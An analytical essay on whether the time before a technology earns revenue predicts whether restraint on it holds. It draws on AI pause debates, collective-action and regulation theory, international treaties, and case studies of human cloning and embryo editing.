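# Time to commercial revenue as a predictor of whether technological restraint holds

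## The claim and how it can be tested

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, sell or use a technology, or to delay or limit it, because of its risks or because people object to it on moral grounds. The record of such decisions is uneven. Nobody sells human clones, but companies sell AI models all over the world despite calls to slow down. In March 2023 some 30,000 people, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their systems. West (2023), announcing an online debate about such a pause in *Debate series*, already thought the letter was unlikely to succeed.

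One explanation for the difference is how soon each technology can make money. On this account, people held back from cloning because there was little to sell in the near future, and they will not hold back from AI, which already offers a great deal to sell. If that is right, past successes give little reason to expect restraint on AI, since they required people to give up little near-term revenue.

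### Versions of the claim

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the law site Verfassungsblog, makes a cautious version of the claim. Maas surveyed technologies that governments and firms delayed or dropped, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and identified features that "appear to have contributed" when an actor held back on its own. One is a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Others are control of the technology by a single institution and public aversion. All of these look absent or weaker in AI. Profitable uses along the way matter because a project that needs twenty years can keep going if it yields something to sell every few years. Without them, it depends on its funders' patience the whole time.

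A commenter on West's announcement made a blunter version of the claim, arguing that the few technologies humanity has left unexploited "have small payoffs delayed far into the future and large costs", and that even a small mistake makes the payoff negative. The examples were genetic engineering, human medicine and nuclear power, though medicine is an odd choice because it is a very large industry. On genetic engineering, the commenter reasoned that a country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait 20 to 30 years for people who might be marginally smarter, and each undetected error could mean lifelong care costing millions.

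AI, by contrast, seemed to be profitable immediately. The comment put the training cost of one OpenAI model at $68 million and the company's revenue at about $1 billion a month. It assumed a 10% profit margin and concluded that the annual return was above 100%. Those inputs imply about $1.2 billion of profit a year, more than seventeen times the training cost. A return that high is a reason to distrust the inputs, which leave out the cost of research and unsuccessful training runs.

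A commenter on Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023) made the same argument without the arithmetic. The essay is about industries that regulation brought to a standstill, and its main example is American nuclear power. The commenter pointed out that a firm can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so lawmakers would find it harder to win support for regulating AI than they did for regulating reactors.

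The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the strongest claim. Their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, which Luke Drago quotes at length and rebuts in *Technocalvinism*, argues that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. The founders accept that governments may delay such a technology or regulate its use, but deny that anyone can forgo it entirely. The advantage must be overwhelming as well as quick, and it need not involve revenue, since their main example is nuclear weapons.

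The forum comment and the Mechanize essay make nearly the same claim in different forms. If every technology that people gave up had a small or late payoff, then people have never given up one with a large and quick payoff. A single clear counterexample would refute both. Maas describes a tendency, which can have exceptions, so only a count of cases could weaken it.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks the economic pull is weaker than all of this implies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that, at a guess, have substantial economic value but have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much of medicine. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines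 from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also observes that countries hold back from cloning and genetically altering humans without any explicit agreement, even though going ahead would make them more competitive.

Grace also cites penicillin, which nobody was trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a medicine until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, against "economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought".

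Grace's list shows that high value does not guarantee rapid pursuit, but it leaves the timing claim open, because Grace selects technologies for their value without asking how soon they would have produced sales. Geoengineering, at least, would have earned no one in particular any money for a long time. Fracking and genetically modified crops did earn money early, and firms sell the products of both on a large scale despite the restrictions. A long wait before the first sale also does not prove that anyone was exercising restraint, since penicillin reached patients late through neglect.

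### What the terms mean

These writers define restraint differently. Maas means an indefinite decision to withhold a technology, while Grace includes anything that deliberately slows it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others. A firm that drops a product for fear of being sued would not qualify, because the harm it is avoiding is to itself. The broad sense of restraint covers delays and limits as well as refusals, so it includes moratoriums, which are pauses intended to be temporary.

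Restraint *holds* when the restricted activity stays rare for years after it becomes technically possible. The count starts then because people cannot refrain from something they are unable to do. Restraint on embryo editing can hold despite an isolated violation, such as that of a scientist in China who went to prison for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies. How many years are enough is a matter of judgement. Most of the historical evidence that Heninger relies on concerns global pauses of about fifty years.

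*Time to commercial revenue* is the number of years between a technology becoming technically possible and its first substantial sales. *Capture of value* is the share of a technology's benefit that its maker can turn into income. A *diffuse payoff*, such as a cooler climate, is a benefit spread so widely that no single actor can capture much of it.

It is easy to run these ideas together, because a payoff that is late, small, uncertain or hard to capture looks equally poor to an investor. Suppose a firm could develop a treatment that will bring in $100 million, for certain, in thirty years. At a discount rate of 7% a year the present value of that sum, meaning what the future income is worth today, is about $13 million. A firm indifferent to risk would do just as well from any of these:

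- a treatment that earns $13 million immediately;
- a 13% chance of earning $100 million immediately;
- a treatment that gives the public $100 million of benefit immediately, of which the firm can charge for only $13 million.

None of the three involves a wait, and the remedies differ. Lower interest rates make the thirty-year project more attractive, a successful trial does the same for the gamble, and a stronger patent helps the firm that cannot charge for what it provides. The distinction matters for reading the claim because Maas describes payoffs that are late and uncertain, the forum comment describes payoffs that are late, small and liable to turn negative, and Mechanize's founders have in mind advantages that are early and huge. Evidence that fits any of these accounts might be evidence about size or risk rather than delay.

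Restraint itself lengthens the time to revenue, because nobody can lawfully sell what the law forbids. If time to revenue is counted as the years to the first sale, every successful ban will show late revenue, and the claim will be true by definition. A test can avoid this by using the revenue people could reasonably expect when they made the decision about restraint. Evidence can come from what firms and investors said at the time, from sales before the restriction or in countries without one, or from sales of the nearest legal product.

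Policymakers' expectations matter as well as investors'. In the discussion under Heninger's essay, one reply argued that few policymakers in 2023 believed AI could produce growth of 20% or more within ten years. They might have expected it to add one percentage point to the growth rate, an incentive no larger than others that countries have turned down. If so, countries could still have restrained a technology with enormous early returns, because their policymakers did not believe in those returns.

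### Rival explanations

Several other things could explain why restraint holds in one case and fails in another, and most cases fit more than one of them.

- **Substitutes.** Mechanize's founders argue that societies could afford to restrict nuclear energy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at nearly the same cost.
- **Moral norms.** One participant in West's thread put the absence of human genetic engineering down to disgust at eugenics, and another, Geoffrey Miller, thought a campaign for an AI pause might draw most of its power from moral stigma.
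- **Technical failure.** Some projects stopped because their backers thought, rightly or wrongly, that the technology would not work or would cost too much.
- **Control points.** Restraint is easier where the activity must pass through a particular supplier, licence, funder or facility, and Heninger notes that at several stages of the AI supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work.
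- **State interest.** Governments pursue or abandon technologies for reasons of security, prestige or bureaucratic rivalry, whatever the commercial prospects.

Some other factors that could explain restraint tend to accompany late revenue, which makes their effects hard to separate from it. For example, a technology that does not yet work has no sales simply because it does not work. Heninger writes that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology exists, the designs and skills exist too, and everyone can see the benefits. A product already on the market therefore differs from an unbuilt one in more than its revenue.

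### What would count for or against the claim

The claim gains support if, among otherwise similar technologies, restraint held mainly where people could expect revenue late and broke down mainly where they could expect it early. The most informative cases are matched pairs, ideally two uses of the same technique that face the same moral objection and technical difficulty, where only one has paying customers waiting. Following a single technology over time can also provide evidence. If restraint breaks down when the first customers appear and little else has changed, that suggests timing is a cause.

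The strongest evidence against the claim would be a case where restraint held on a product that was already earning good money, especially if no substitute was ready when the restriction began. If a substitute was ready, the case would still be evidence against the idea that early revenue defeats restraint by itself, but not against Mechanize's narrower version. Technologies that went ahead despite serious objections, long before anyone could expect to profit, are also evidence against timing as a predictor, but not against the universal versions, which concern only what people gave up. A case where the payoff was late, the experiments kept failing and the public was appalled provides very little evidence either way.

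Before checking whether restraint held, testers also have to settle how soon and how large the expected revenue was. Otherwise the claim is open to Drago's complaint that it is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was never important.

The historical record has gaps that no coding rule can fill. *Resistance Is Futile*, an essay in the newsletter The Convivial Society, quotes the historian Thomas Misa on the technological "paths not taken", which the victors' histories often suppress or ignore. Maas similarly notes that the weapons states built are remembered far better than the ones they turned down. People also tend to assume in hindsight that a rejected technology could never have worked. Ideas that never reached a customer are probably the easiest to forget, so the missing cases are likely to be ones where revenue was far off. That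 would hide some of the restraint that the claim predicts.

Collections of successful restraint can't show on their own whether early revenue makes restraint less likely, because that requires comparing successes with failures. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes a search for cases in which actors had a strong incentive to develop or deploy a technology and held back or hesitated. The first case studies covered geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. A commenter on Heninger's essay, which draws on this work, objected that the essay's list left out technologies that people had tried and failed to stop, and suggested that these were much easier to produce cheaply and undetected than nuclear power. Such collections can still show that restraint sometimes survives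 a strong incentive, and one good example is enough to cast doubt on universal versions of the claim.

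## Economic and political reasons why early revenue should weaken restraint

Early revenue makes firms more tempted to break restrictions and creates a group of people who will campaign against them. The temptation is easier to quantify than the campaigning.

### What a firm gives up by complying

Suppose a firm could earn a profit of π a year from a restricted product, starting after a delay of T years and continuing indefinitely. If the firm discounts future income at a rate r, the present value of that profit is

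π / (r(1 + r)^T)

If sales start in T years and then bring in a yearly profit of π forever, those profits are worth π/r when sales start and (π/r)/(1 + r)^T today, where r is the yearly discount rate. A firm that cares only about money breaks the restriction if the value today exceeds the expected penalty. That penalty is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the fine, plus any loss from damage to the firm's reputation.

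At a discount rate of 15%, which an investor might demand from a risky venture, a profit of $100 million a year is worth about $667 million if it starts now and about $41 million if it starts in 20 years. If breaking the rule has an expected cost of $200 million, a firm that could sell immediately will break it and a firm with a 20-year wait will not. The break-even delay is between eight and nine years.

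This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5%, profits that start in 20 years are worth about $754 million, which is more than the impatient firm would pay for the same profits starting immediately. A government might well use a rate that low. Larger profits can also make up for delay, but at 15% they would have to be about 16 times as large to offset a 20-year wait.

The example also assumes that the firm bears the penalty today. If the law forbids only sales, the firm risks no penalty until it sells, so the fine and the damage to its reputation are 20 years away too. Discounting then shrinks the gain and the penalty by the same factor, so the delay doesn't affect whether breaking the rule is profitable.

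Delay still affects whether the firm develops the product, because it has to pay for research long before it sells anything. With future profits worth $41 million today, no firm would spend $50 million on development, even if the product were legal. To outsiders this would look like restraint, but the firm's reason would be financial. A long wait for revenue should therefore help restraint hold most where the rules cover research or where development is expensive.

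A firm that is already selling a product has more to lose from a ban than one that only plans to sell an equally lucrative product. It has paid for the research and the factory and can't recover that money, while the other firm hasn't yet spent it. Existing sales also show that people want the product.

### Who organises against a restriction

Firms can also try to change the rules. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) offered an explanation of why they often succeed against a public that outnumbers them. He argued that people who share an interest do not automatically act on it. In a large group, each member's contribution makes almost no difference, and everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped. Rational members therefore leave the work to others, unless someone compels them to contribute or offers a separate reward for joining. In a small group,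 one member may gain enough to justify doing the work alone.

Suppose a ban would cost ten firms $100 million each and spare 100 million people $20 of harm each. The public would gain twice what the firms lose. But any one firm could spend $10 million to defeat the ban and still come out well ahead, while no member of the public would spend much to avoid $20 of harm.

Olson's evidence came from mid-twentieth-century American lobbying. Business accounted for 825 of the 1,247 organisations in an official index of lobbies, and 153 of the 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. These counts show that business organises readily, but they are weaker evidence that its lobbying succeeds.

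Timing matters because an industry that does not exist yet has no trade association. Once sales begin, firms, workers, customers and a tax authority all have something to lose. On Olson's logic, only the firms can be relied on to lobby against a ban, because workers and customers are numerous and have the same trouble organising as the public that the ban would protect.

Olson also thought an industry's power was greatest on narrow matters such as tariffs and tax loopholes. On questions that divide a whole country, it faces unions and other large organisations. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to block measures it opposed. Early revenue should therefore help an industry more in loosening an obscure licensing rule than in defeating a widely debated ban.

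James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, classified policies by who bears their costs and who benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book Wilson edited, lists his four types. In client politics, a few people benefit and everyone bears the costs, as with a subsidy for one product. In entrepreneurial politics, a few people bear the costs and everyone benefits. Costs and benefits both fall on small groups in interest-group politics, and both are widely spread in majoritarian politics.

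A ban on a profitable technology usually belongs to entrepreneurial politics. Wilson pointed out that similar laws do pass, though one might expect them to fail. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) gives his example of American car safety laws in the 1960s, which passed over the objections of well-organised business groups. Wilson thought that new policies tend to follow dramatic events or changes in public opinion. When legislators revise a policy, the outcome depends more on who gains and loses, and on how far the original decision settled the moral question.

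Early revenue seems to threaten a restriction's survival more than its adoption. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) summarises an older theory by Marver Bernstein that is consistent with this. In Bernstein's theory, public anger leads to the creation of a regulator, the public's attention moves on, and the regulator gradually develops friendly relations with the industry.

Melnick thinks this happens less often than Olson and Bernstein imply, and calls their models "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". American environmental rules grew stricter over time. Reformers who knew about the danger of capture wrote statutes with strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue, and groups such as the Sierra Club kept going on small donations from people who believed in the cause. These groups could also threaten to rouse voters who normally paid no attention. A restriction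 on a profitable product can last, but it probably needs somebody to keep defending it after the original scandal has faded.

### Lock-in

Wilson's scheme is harder to apply when nobody knows who will gain or lose, as is often the case with new technologies. DeLong credits this point to another reviewer, Peter Schuck. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is often too much a part of the economy to control easily, according to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). The best-known statement of this dilemma, quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*, begins: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

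A technology gets harder to control as people adapt to it, a process known as lock-in. In an account published by USC Dornsife, Erik van der Vleuten lists technical standards, factories, supply lines, trained workers and markets among the things that have built up by the time a technology matures. Users may also have arranged their daily lives around it. A ban then burdens many people who never earned anything from selling the product.

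Lock-in and revenue usually grow together because sales pay for expansion, but either can occur without the other. A free product can become nearly impossible to remove if enough other products depend on it, and a luxury can make its seller rich without anyone else needing it. If lock-in rather than revenue defeats restraint, the number of people who rely on a technology should be a better predictor of whether restraint holds than the date of the first sale.

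Revenue may also affect what people believe about the risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) describes an argument by Donald Ludwig and colleagues about fisheries and other natural resources. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can sustain, so those who profit from a larger catch press officials to accept optimistic estimates. The same could happen with a technology whose dangers are disputed, and early revenue would then delay agreement that restraint is necessary.

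### How revenue can make restraint easier

Parson thinks Collingridge's dilemma is real but far from disabling, because industrial democracies have brought many risks under control after the technology was in wide use. Advocates of control usually lose the first one or two disputes and then start winning. As an activity grows, its harms become harder to dismiss as too small to matter, and engineers show that cleaner methods work and are affordable. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first," Parson writes, and clean them up afterwards. Parson acknowledges that this counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

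Sales help regulators more directly. Customers must be able to find a seller, so regulators can find it too. It has premises, accounts and usually a bank, so a government can license it, tax it or let injured people sue it. It also has something to lose. A start-up with $5 million can pay at most $5 million, however large the statutory fine, while a firm with a business worth $667 million has a strong reason to keep its licence. The expected penalty in the model therefore tends to rise with the firm's wealth.

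Airlines carry paying passengers under very strict safety controls, and Parson attributes part of civil aviation's good safety record to the limited number of technically competent organisations that run the system. Such control points are harder to find when a capability is cheap and widely distributed. Parson worried about gene-editing kits that cost about $200, because thousands of hobbyists are difficult to supervise.

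However, the rules for cars and airlines set limits, and nobody was trying to get rid of either. A firm obeys the conditions of a licence because it wants to go on selling. If the government wants the product gone, the firm loses that motive and spends its wealth on lawyers and lobbyists instead. Taxes have a similar drawback, because they discourage use but also give the treasury an interest in continued sales. The argument that revenue helps regulators is convincing for safety rules but much less so for prohibitions.

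Officials who issue licences have incentives of their own. DeLong, drawing on Wilson's book, notes that American drug regulators fear approving a harmful drug much more than they fear patients dying while a drug that might have saved them awaits approval. Such an agency may hold back a lucrative product for years, because it will be blamed for a disaster and get little credit for anything it approves.

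A firm's loss from a ban is the difference between what the restricted product earns and what the firm could earn by selling something else. If the $100 million product has a substitute that would bring the same firm $90 million a year, a ban costs it $10 million a year, or about $67 million in present value at 15%. That is a tenth of the loss without a substitute, even though the product is already on sale. Some firms even profit from a ban, which can happen when their rivals have no substitute.

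Bruce Yandle called the resulting coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists support Sunday closing laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut legal competitors for a day. Melnick cites the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, when environmentalists joined eastern producers of high-sulphur coal in backing a requirement for scrubbers, which remove sulphur from power-station smoke. American makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, likewise endorsed the treaty against CFCs once they saw a profit in it. But Melnick finds that firms rarely get such rules without allies who want them for other reasons, and that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. A substitute makes a ban easier to win, but someone other than the firms that would profit normally has to start the campaign.

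Other actors, including states, want things that revenue does not measure. A scientist may want to publish first, and gets that reward as soon as the experiment works, even if a commercial product is decades away or will never exist. When physicists planned new particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought the collisions might start a process that would destroy the Earth. The laboratories had nothing to sell, but they went ahead after assessments persuaded the experts involved that the risk was acceptable. Parson includes the colliders among cases where control was relatively easy, because governments fund such research and the researchers know one another. The absence of revenue left public funders able to impose restraint, even though it did not lead the laboratories to hold back.

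### Restraint between countries

A country that restrains its own firms may lose business to another country. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, has worked out when agreements can prevent this. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) starts from the fact that no outside authority can make a country join a treaty or obey it, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay in and comply, given how the others will respond. The main obstacle is free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself.

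Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back from a dangerous technology gives all ten, including itself, a benefit worth 1. Holding back costs a country 3. If all ten hold back, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 if none does. But a country that goes ahead while the other nine hold back gets 9. A country gains 2 more by going ahead whatever the others do, so without enforcement none holds back. If the cost were only 0.5, every country would hold back even without a treaty.

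In this example, a country's choice depends on whether it loses more from restraint than it gains. Distant revenue is worth less today, which makes the loss smaller, so timing has some influence. But if the harm would also arrive only when the product does, the delay reduces the benefit of restraint in the same proportion, and the temptation to free-ride is as strong as before. Katja Grace observes that countries refrain from cloning people without any agreement. This reasoning would imply that each country thinks it has little to lose by refraining, though late revenue is only one possible reason for that.

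Restraint is harder to enforce when the temptation to abandon it is larger, because deterrence then requires a harsher punishment. Punishing another country usually hurts the countries that do the punishing, so the threat may not be believed. Barrett rejects the theoretical result that patient countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain any level of cooperation, because it assumes that they never renegotiate. Real countries do, and full cooperation may then be out of reach for any group of three or more. The models in Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly imply that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

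Trade restrictions sometimes solve the problem, as they did for CFCs. The threat to impose them was credible because treaty members themselves wanted to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Sales can also help restraint here, because treaty members can refuse to buy a product that crosses borders. They can't put the same pressure on research that a government conducts in secret.

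### Where the predictions differ

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same case. Wilson thought a single explanation of regulation would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease. The situations below help to separate the mechanisms.

| Situation | If time to revenue decides | If something else decides |
|---|---|---|
| A product sells well, but its makers own a good substitute | Restraint fails | Restraint holds, because the makers lose little |
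| Sales are decades away, but scientists or states want the result now | Restraint holds | Work goes ahead unless a funder or other control point stops it |
| A product earns money early and has few, easily identified sellers | Restraint fails | Limits on its use hold, though a ban may not |
| Sales are far off, and most of the harm would fall on other countries | Restraint holds | Countries free-ride unless they can punish one another |
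| Revenue arrives early, but few people depend on the product | Restraint fails | Restraint can hold, because there is little lock-in |

The order of events also provides evidence. If early revenue weakens restraint through politics, a restriction should loosen after sales begin, probably through amendments and exemptions that attract little attention. If Parson's pattern is more typical, rules should be weak at first and tighten as sales grow. If the present-value model is right about penalties, a long wait for revenue should protect a restriction on research more than it protects a ban on only the finished product.

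## Human cloning and embryo editing, compared with the related services that are sold

People who think societies can hold back from a technology often give human cloning and embryo editing as examples. Nobody sells either, but companies sell closely related services. A pet owner can buy a clone of a dead dog, and a couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted disease risk, height or IQ. Each service relies on the same body of science as the technology it resembles, so comparing the two avoids some of the differences that make other cases hard to interpret. The comparison is closer for embryos than for clones, because screening and editing embryos provoke much the same moral objection, whereas few people would object as strongly to cloning a dog as to cloning a child.

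### Cloned animals and the missing human clone

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with that of a cell from the animal they want to copy, then prompt the egg to divide. If an embryo develops, they transfer it to a surrogate mother. Researchers at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh used this method in 1996 to produce Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Of the 277 eggs they reconstructed, 29 became embryos that they could transfer, and the 13 ewes that received them produced one lamb.

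In 1997 President Bill Clinton imposed a moratorium on federal funding for research on cloning humans. Congress has never outlawed privately funded attempts, although some states have. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration that called on member states to prohibit human cloning. More countries opposed cloning babies than the vote suggests. Britain, for example, voted against the declaration despite its own ban, because the wording also seemed to cover cloned embryos for medical research.

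Many technologists thought these measures were futile. Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, reviewed old issues of WIRED magazine and found that its writers insisted between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was coming. Richard Seed, a physicist who had promised to clone a person before any ban could pass, wrote there in 1998: "There's no way you can stop science." The cover of the February 2001 issue carried a prediction that someone would clone a human within twelve months. In the same issue, the president of Infigen, an animal-cloning company, said it had surely happened already because the procedure was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religion that believes in UFOs, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence.

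These predictions are useful because they record what people expected at the time. The 2001 article described a rich man who wanted a copy of his dead son, and its author reasoned that demand would probably lead to supply. So at least some people close to the field expected paying customers almost immediately, though not many of them.

Animal cloning did find customers, but it is a small luxury business. Genetic Savings & Clone, a Californian company, sold a cloned cat for $50,000 in 2004, eight years after Dolly, and closed in 2006 after selling only a few. ViaGen, a Texan company, has since charged about $50,000 for a dog or cat and about $85,000 for a horse. Sooam, a South Korean laboratory that charged around $100,000 a dog, reported several hundred cloned dogs by the mid-2010s. Polo has been one of the better markets, and a clone of a famous Argentine mare sold for about $800,000 at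 auction in 2010. American food regulators concluded in 2008 that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other, but farmers mainly clone prize breeding animals because a clone costs far more than a conventionally bred calf. Companies don't publish complete sales figures, but their claims suggest they have sold thousands of cloned animals over two decades.

A market for copies of loved ones therefore existed, at prices that many rich people could pay. Experiments on monkeys are the best clue to why nobody extended it to people. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, after transferring 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates. When the team used cells from adult monkeys instead, 42 surrogates produced two live infants, and both died within two days. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported better results with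 a technique that replaces the cells that form the placenta, but even then seven surrogates yielded one healthy monkey.

A customer who wants to copy a particular person needs cloning that works with adult cells, or at least with cells taken after birth. For most of the period in which people have refrained from human cloning, this did not work in any primate. The more successful version of cloning would have required about ten women for each baby. A dog breeder can accept failed pregnancies and sickly newborns and add the cost to the price, but no clinic could do that with women and children, even if the law allowed cloning.

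Karpf puts more weight on institutions. In one of WIRED's pieces, a short story, university biologists defy Clinton's moratorium and secretly clone a child. Karpf points out that real scientists would have had to lie to their ethics board and falsify annual reports, and the whole team would have lost their careers for an experiment that would probably fail. He also argues, following the economist Mariana Mazzucato, that private investors avoid basic research. They will back a hundred companies in the hope that three succeed, but they won't fund work whose odds nobody can estimate. Government funding therefore gave Clinton a means of controlling the research, which he used.

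The two explanations are hard to separate because a ban on funding also keeps the biology difficult. Failure rates fall with practice, and nobody was funding practice on human embryos with the aim of producing a baby. But if bans had been the main obstacle, places without one should have produced a clone, or at least a credible attempt. A private attempt was legal in much of the United States, and several people with money and a strong motive said publicly that they would make one. Their failure suggests that biology was the main obstacle in those years. The case for restraint is stronger after 2013, when scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells. The cloned monkeys followed five years later, but nobody is known to have gone on to try to produce a cloned baby.

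Human cloning therefore counts as evidence about restraint only from about 2018, if at all. It is a much weaker precedent than its fame suggests, both for the claim that restraint works and for the claim that it works only when commercial revenue is years away.

### What the law forbids in embryo editing

Embryo editing is a better case because someone has done it. Germline editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that descendants inherit the change. Usually, a scientist injects an egg with sperm and with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and tries to get the cell to rewrite the sequence as it repairs the cut. Doctors already use CRISPR on body cells that patients do not pass on to their children. In 2023, Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, became the first such treatment to win American approval.

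In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to try to make children immune to HIV and had used them to start pregnancies. Three children were born. Scientists immediately objected that the technique was too new to use in reproduction and that the change amounted to enhancement, according to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025), a WIRED report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. He was not selling anything and seems to have mainly wanted fame. After his release he posted that the world owed him a Nobel Prize, according to Biopolitical Times' *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. When that article appeared in mid-2025, nobody knew of any other edited babies. It was written for a group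 that campaigns against germline editing, which would have had good reason to mention any others.

No country allows pregnancies with edited embryos, and 70 have laws against them, according to an editorial in The Guardian (2026). The American restriction is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for the past decade. The rider, known as the Aderholt Amendment, stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal for a clinical study with edited embryos. Testing a new treatment on people requires the FDA's permission, so the rider amounts to a ban on such pregnancies. It does not cover laboratory work, so privately funded scientists may edit embryos in a dish, according to a 2025 Bloomberg report reprinted in Jewish World Review.

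The rider lapses unless Congress renews it, and few voters have heard of it. On Mancur Olson's account of lobbying, a small, motivated industry should be able to remove such a narrow provision. Its survival might mean that embryo editing has no real industry. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, credits the rider with having "held a line" while people debate whether the pause should become permanent, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

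Licensing is a second control point that gets less attention. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where scientists developed two newer and gentler forms of CRISPR, forbids germline use in its written licences. A company that wanted to sell edited embryos would need a different tool or a different licence. Universities and other non-profits can use the Broad's tools for internal research without a written licence.

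In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international ban on germline editing. Two were scientific societies, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and its international counterpart, and the third was an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. They cited safety, lack of medical need and the danger of enhancement for a privileged few. Their members include large biotechnology companies, so an industry with revenue was asking for restraint on a related technology that had none.

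The companies probably have more to fear from a scandal that turns the public or regulators against gene therapy in general than from losing patients to embryo editing. A gene therapy for a living patient can cost $2 million or more, while the start-ups have suggested that editing might eventually cost about $5,000 an embryo. That price gap could make the organisations look like bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's sense, but editing alone could have spared very few of their patients the disease, as the next figures show. Whichever motive is stronger, early revenue from one use of CRISPR has created an organised interest in restraining another.

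### Who would need it, and who might want it

Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it without editing, by having a clinic test their IVF embryos and transfer one that did not inherit the condition. If a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent has one, on average three quarters of their embryos will not have the disease, so testing usually finds one to transfer. Testing fails if both parents have two faulty copies, because every embryo will too. It also fails for a disease that requires only one faulty copy if either parent has two, because every embryo will inherit one.

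Such couples are very rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could strictly benefit from editing. The researchers thought this was probably too high, because it ignored the effect of serious illness on life expectancy and choice of partner. Numbers are larger elsewhere. A 2020 report by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society estimated that there might be up to 200 couples in India certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Few of those couples could pay what an American clinic would charge.

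Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, concluded from these figures that "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement", in a slide he showed at a conference in Berkeley in 2025. He told the audience that people wanted taller babies or, above all, smarter ones. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises the start-up Preventive, sees a medical market among older women, who may produce only one or two embryos in each round of IVF. Repairing one might spare a woman several more rounds. But scientists inject CRISPR before an embryo is old enough to test, so they would have to treat healthy embryos along with the faulty ones.

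Rough arithmetic shows that the commercial value of embryo editing depends heavily on who the customers are. A family buying ten edited embryos at $5,000 each would pay $50,000, all of which is generously treated here as profit. Twelve such families a year would bring in $600,000. At a discount rate of 15%, that income would be worth $4 million if it started today and about $1 million if it started in ten years. Neither figure would justify a serious research programme. If parents instead bought editing for one in ten of the roughly 96,000 American babies conceived through IVF each year, they would spend $480 million a year. That income would be worth $3.2 billion if it started today and about $790 million if it started in ten years.

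The wait cuts the value of embryo editing to a quarter for both groups of customers, but switching from patients with no alternative to people who want enhancement multiplies it by 800. Time to revenue therefore makes little difference to whether investors find embryo editing attractive. It looks worthless to those who think only of patients with no alternative, even with immediate sales, and attractive to those who believe in enhancement, even with a long delay.

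The enhancement market may not exist. Many genes influence intelligence, each slightly, and many experts doubt that editing could change it reliably. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thinks editing for disease could have a future if it proves safe but has little confidence in attempts to raise intelligence.

Estimates of how long the wait would be also differ. Berry said a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. In June 2025, Amato thought the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The three organisations that called for a ban estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

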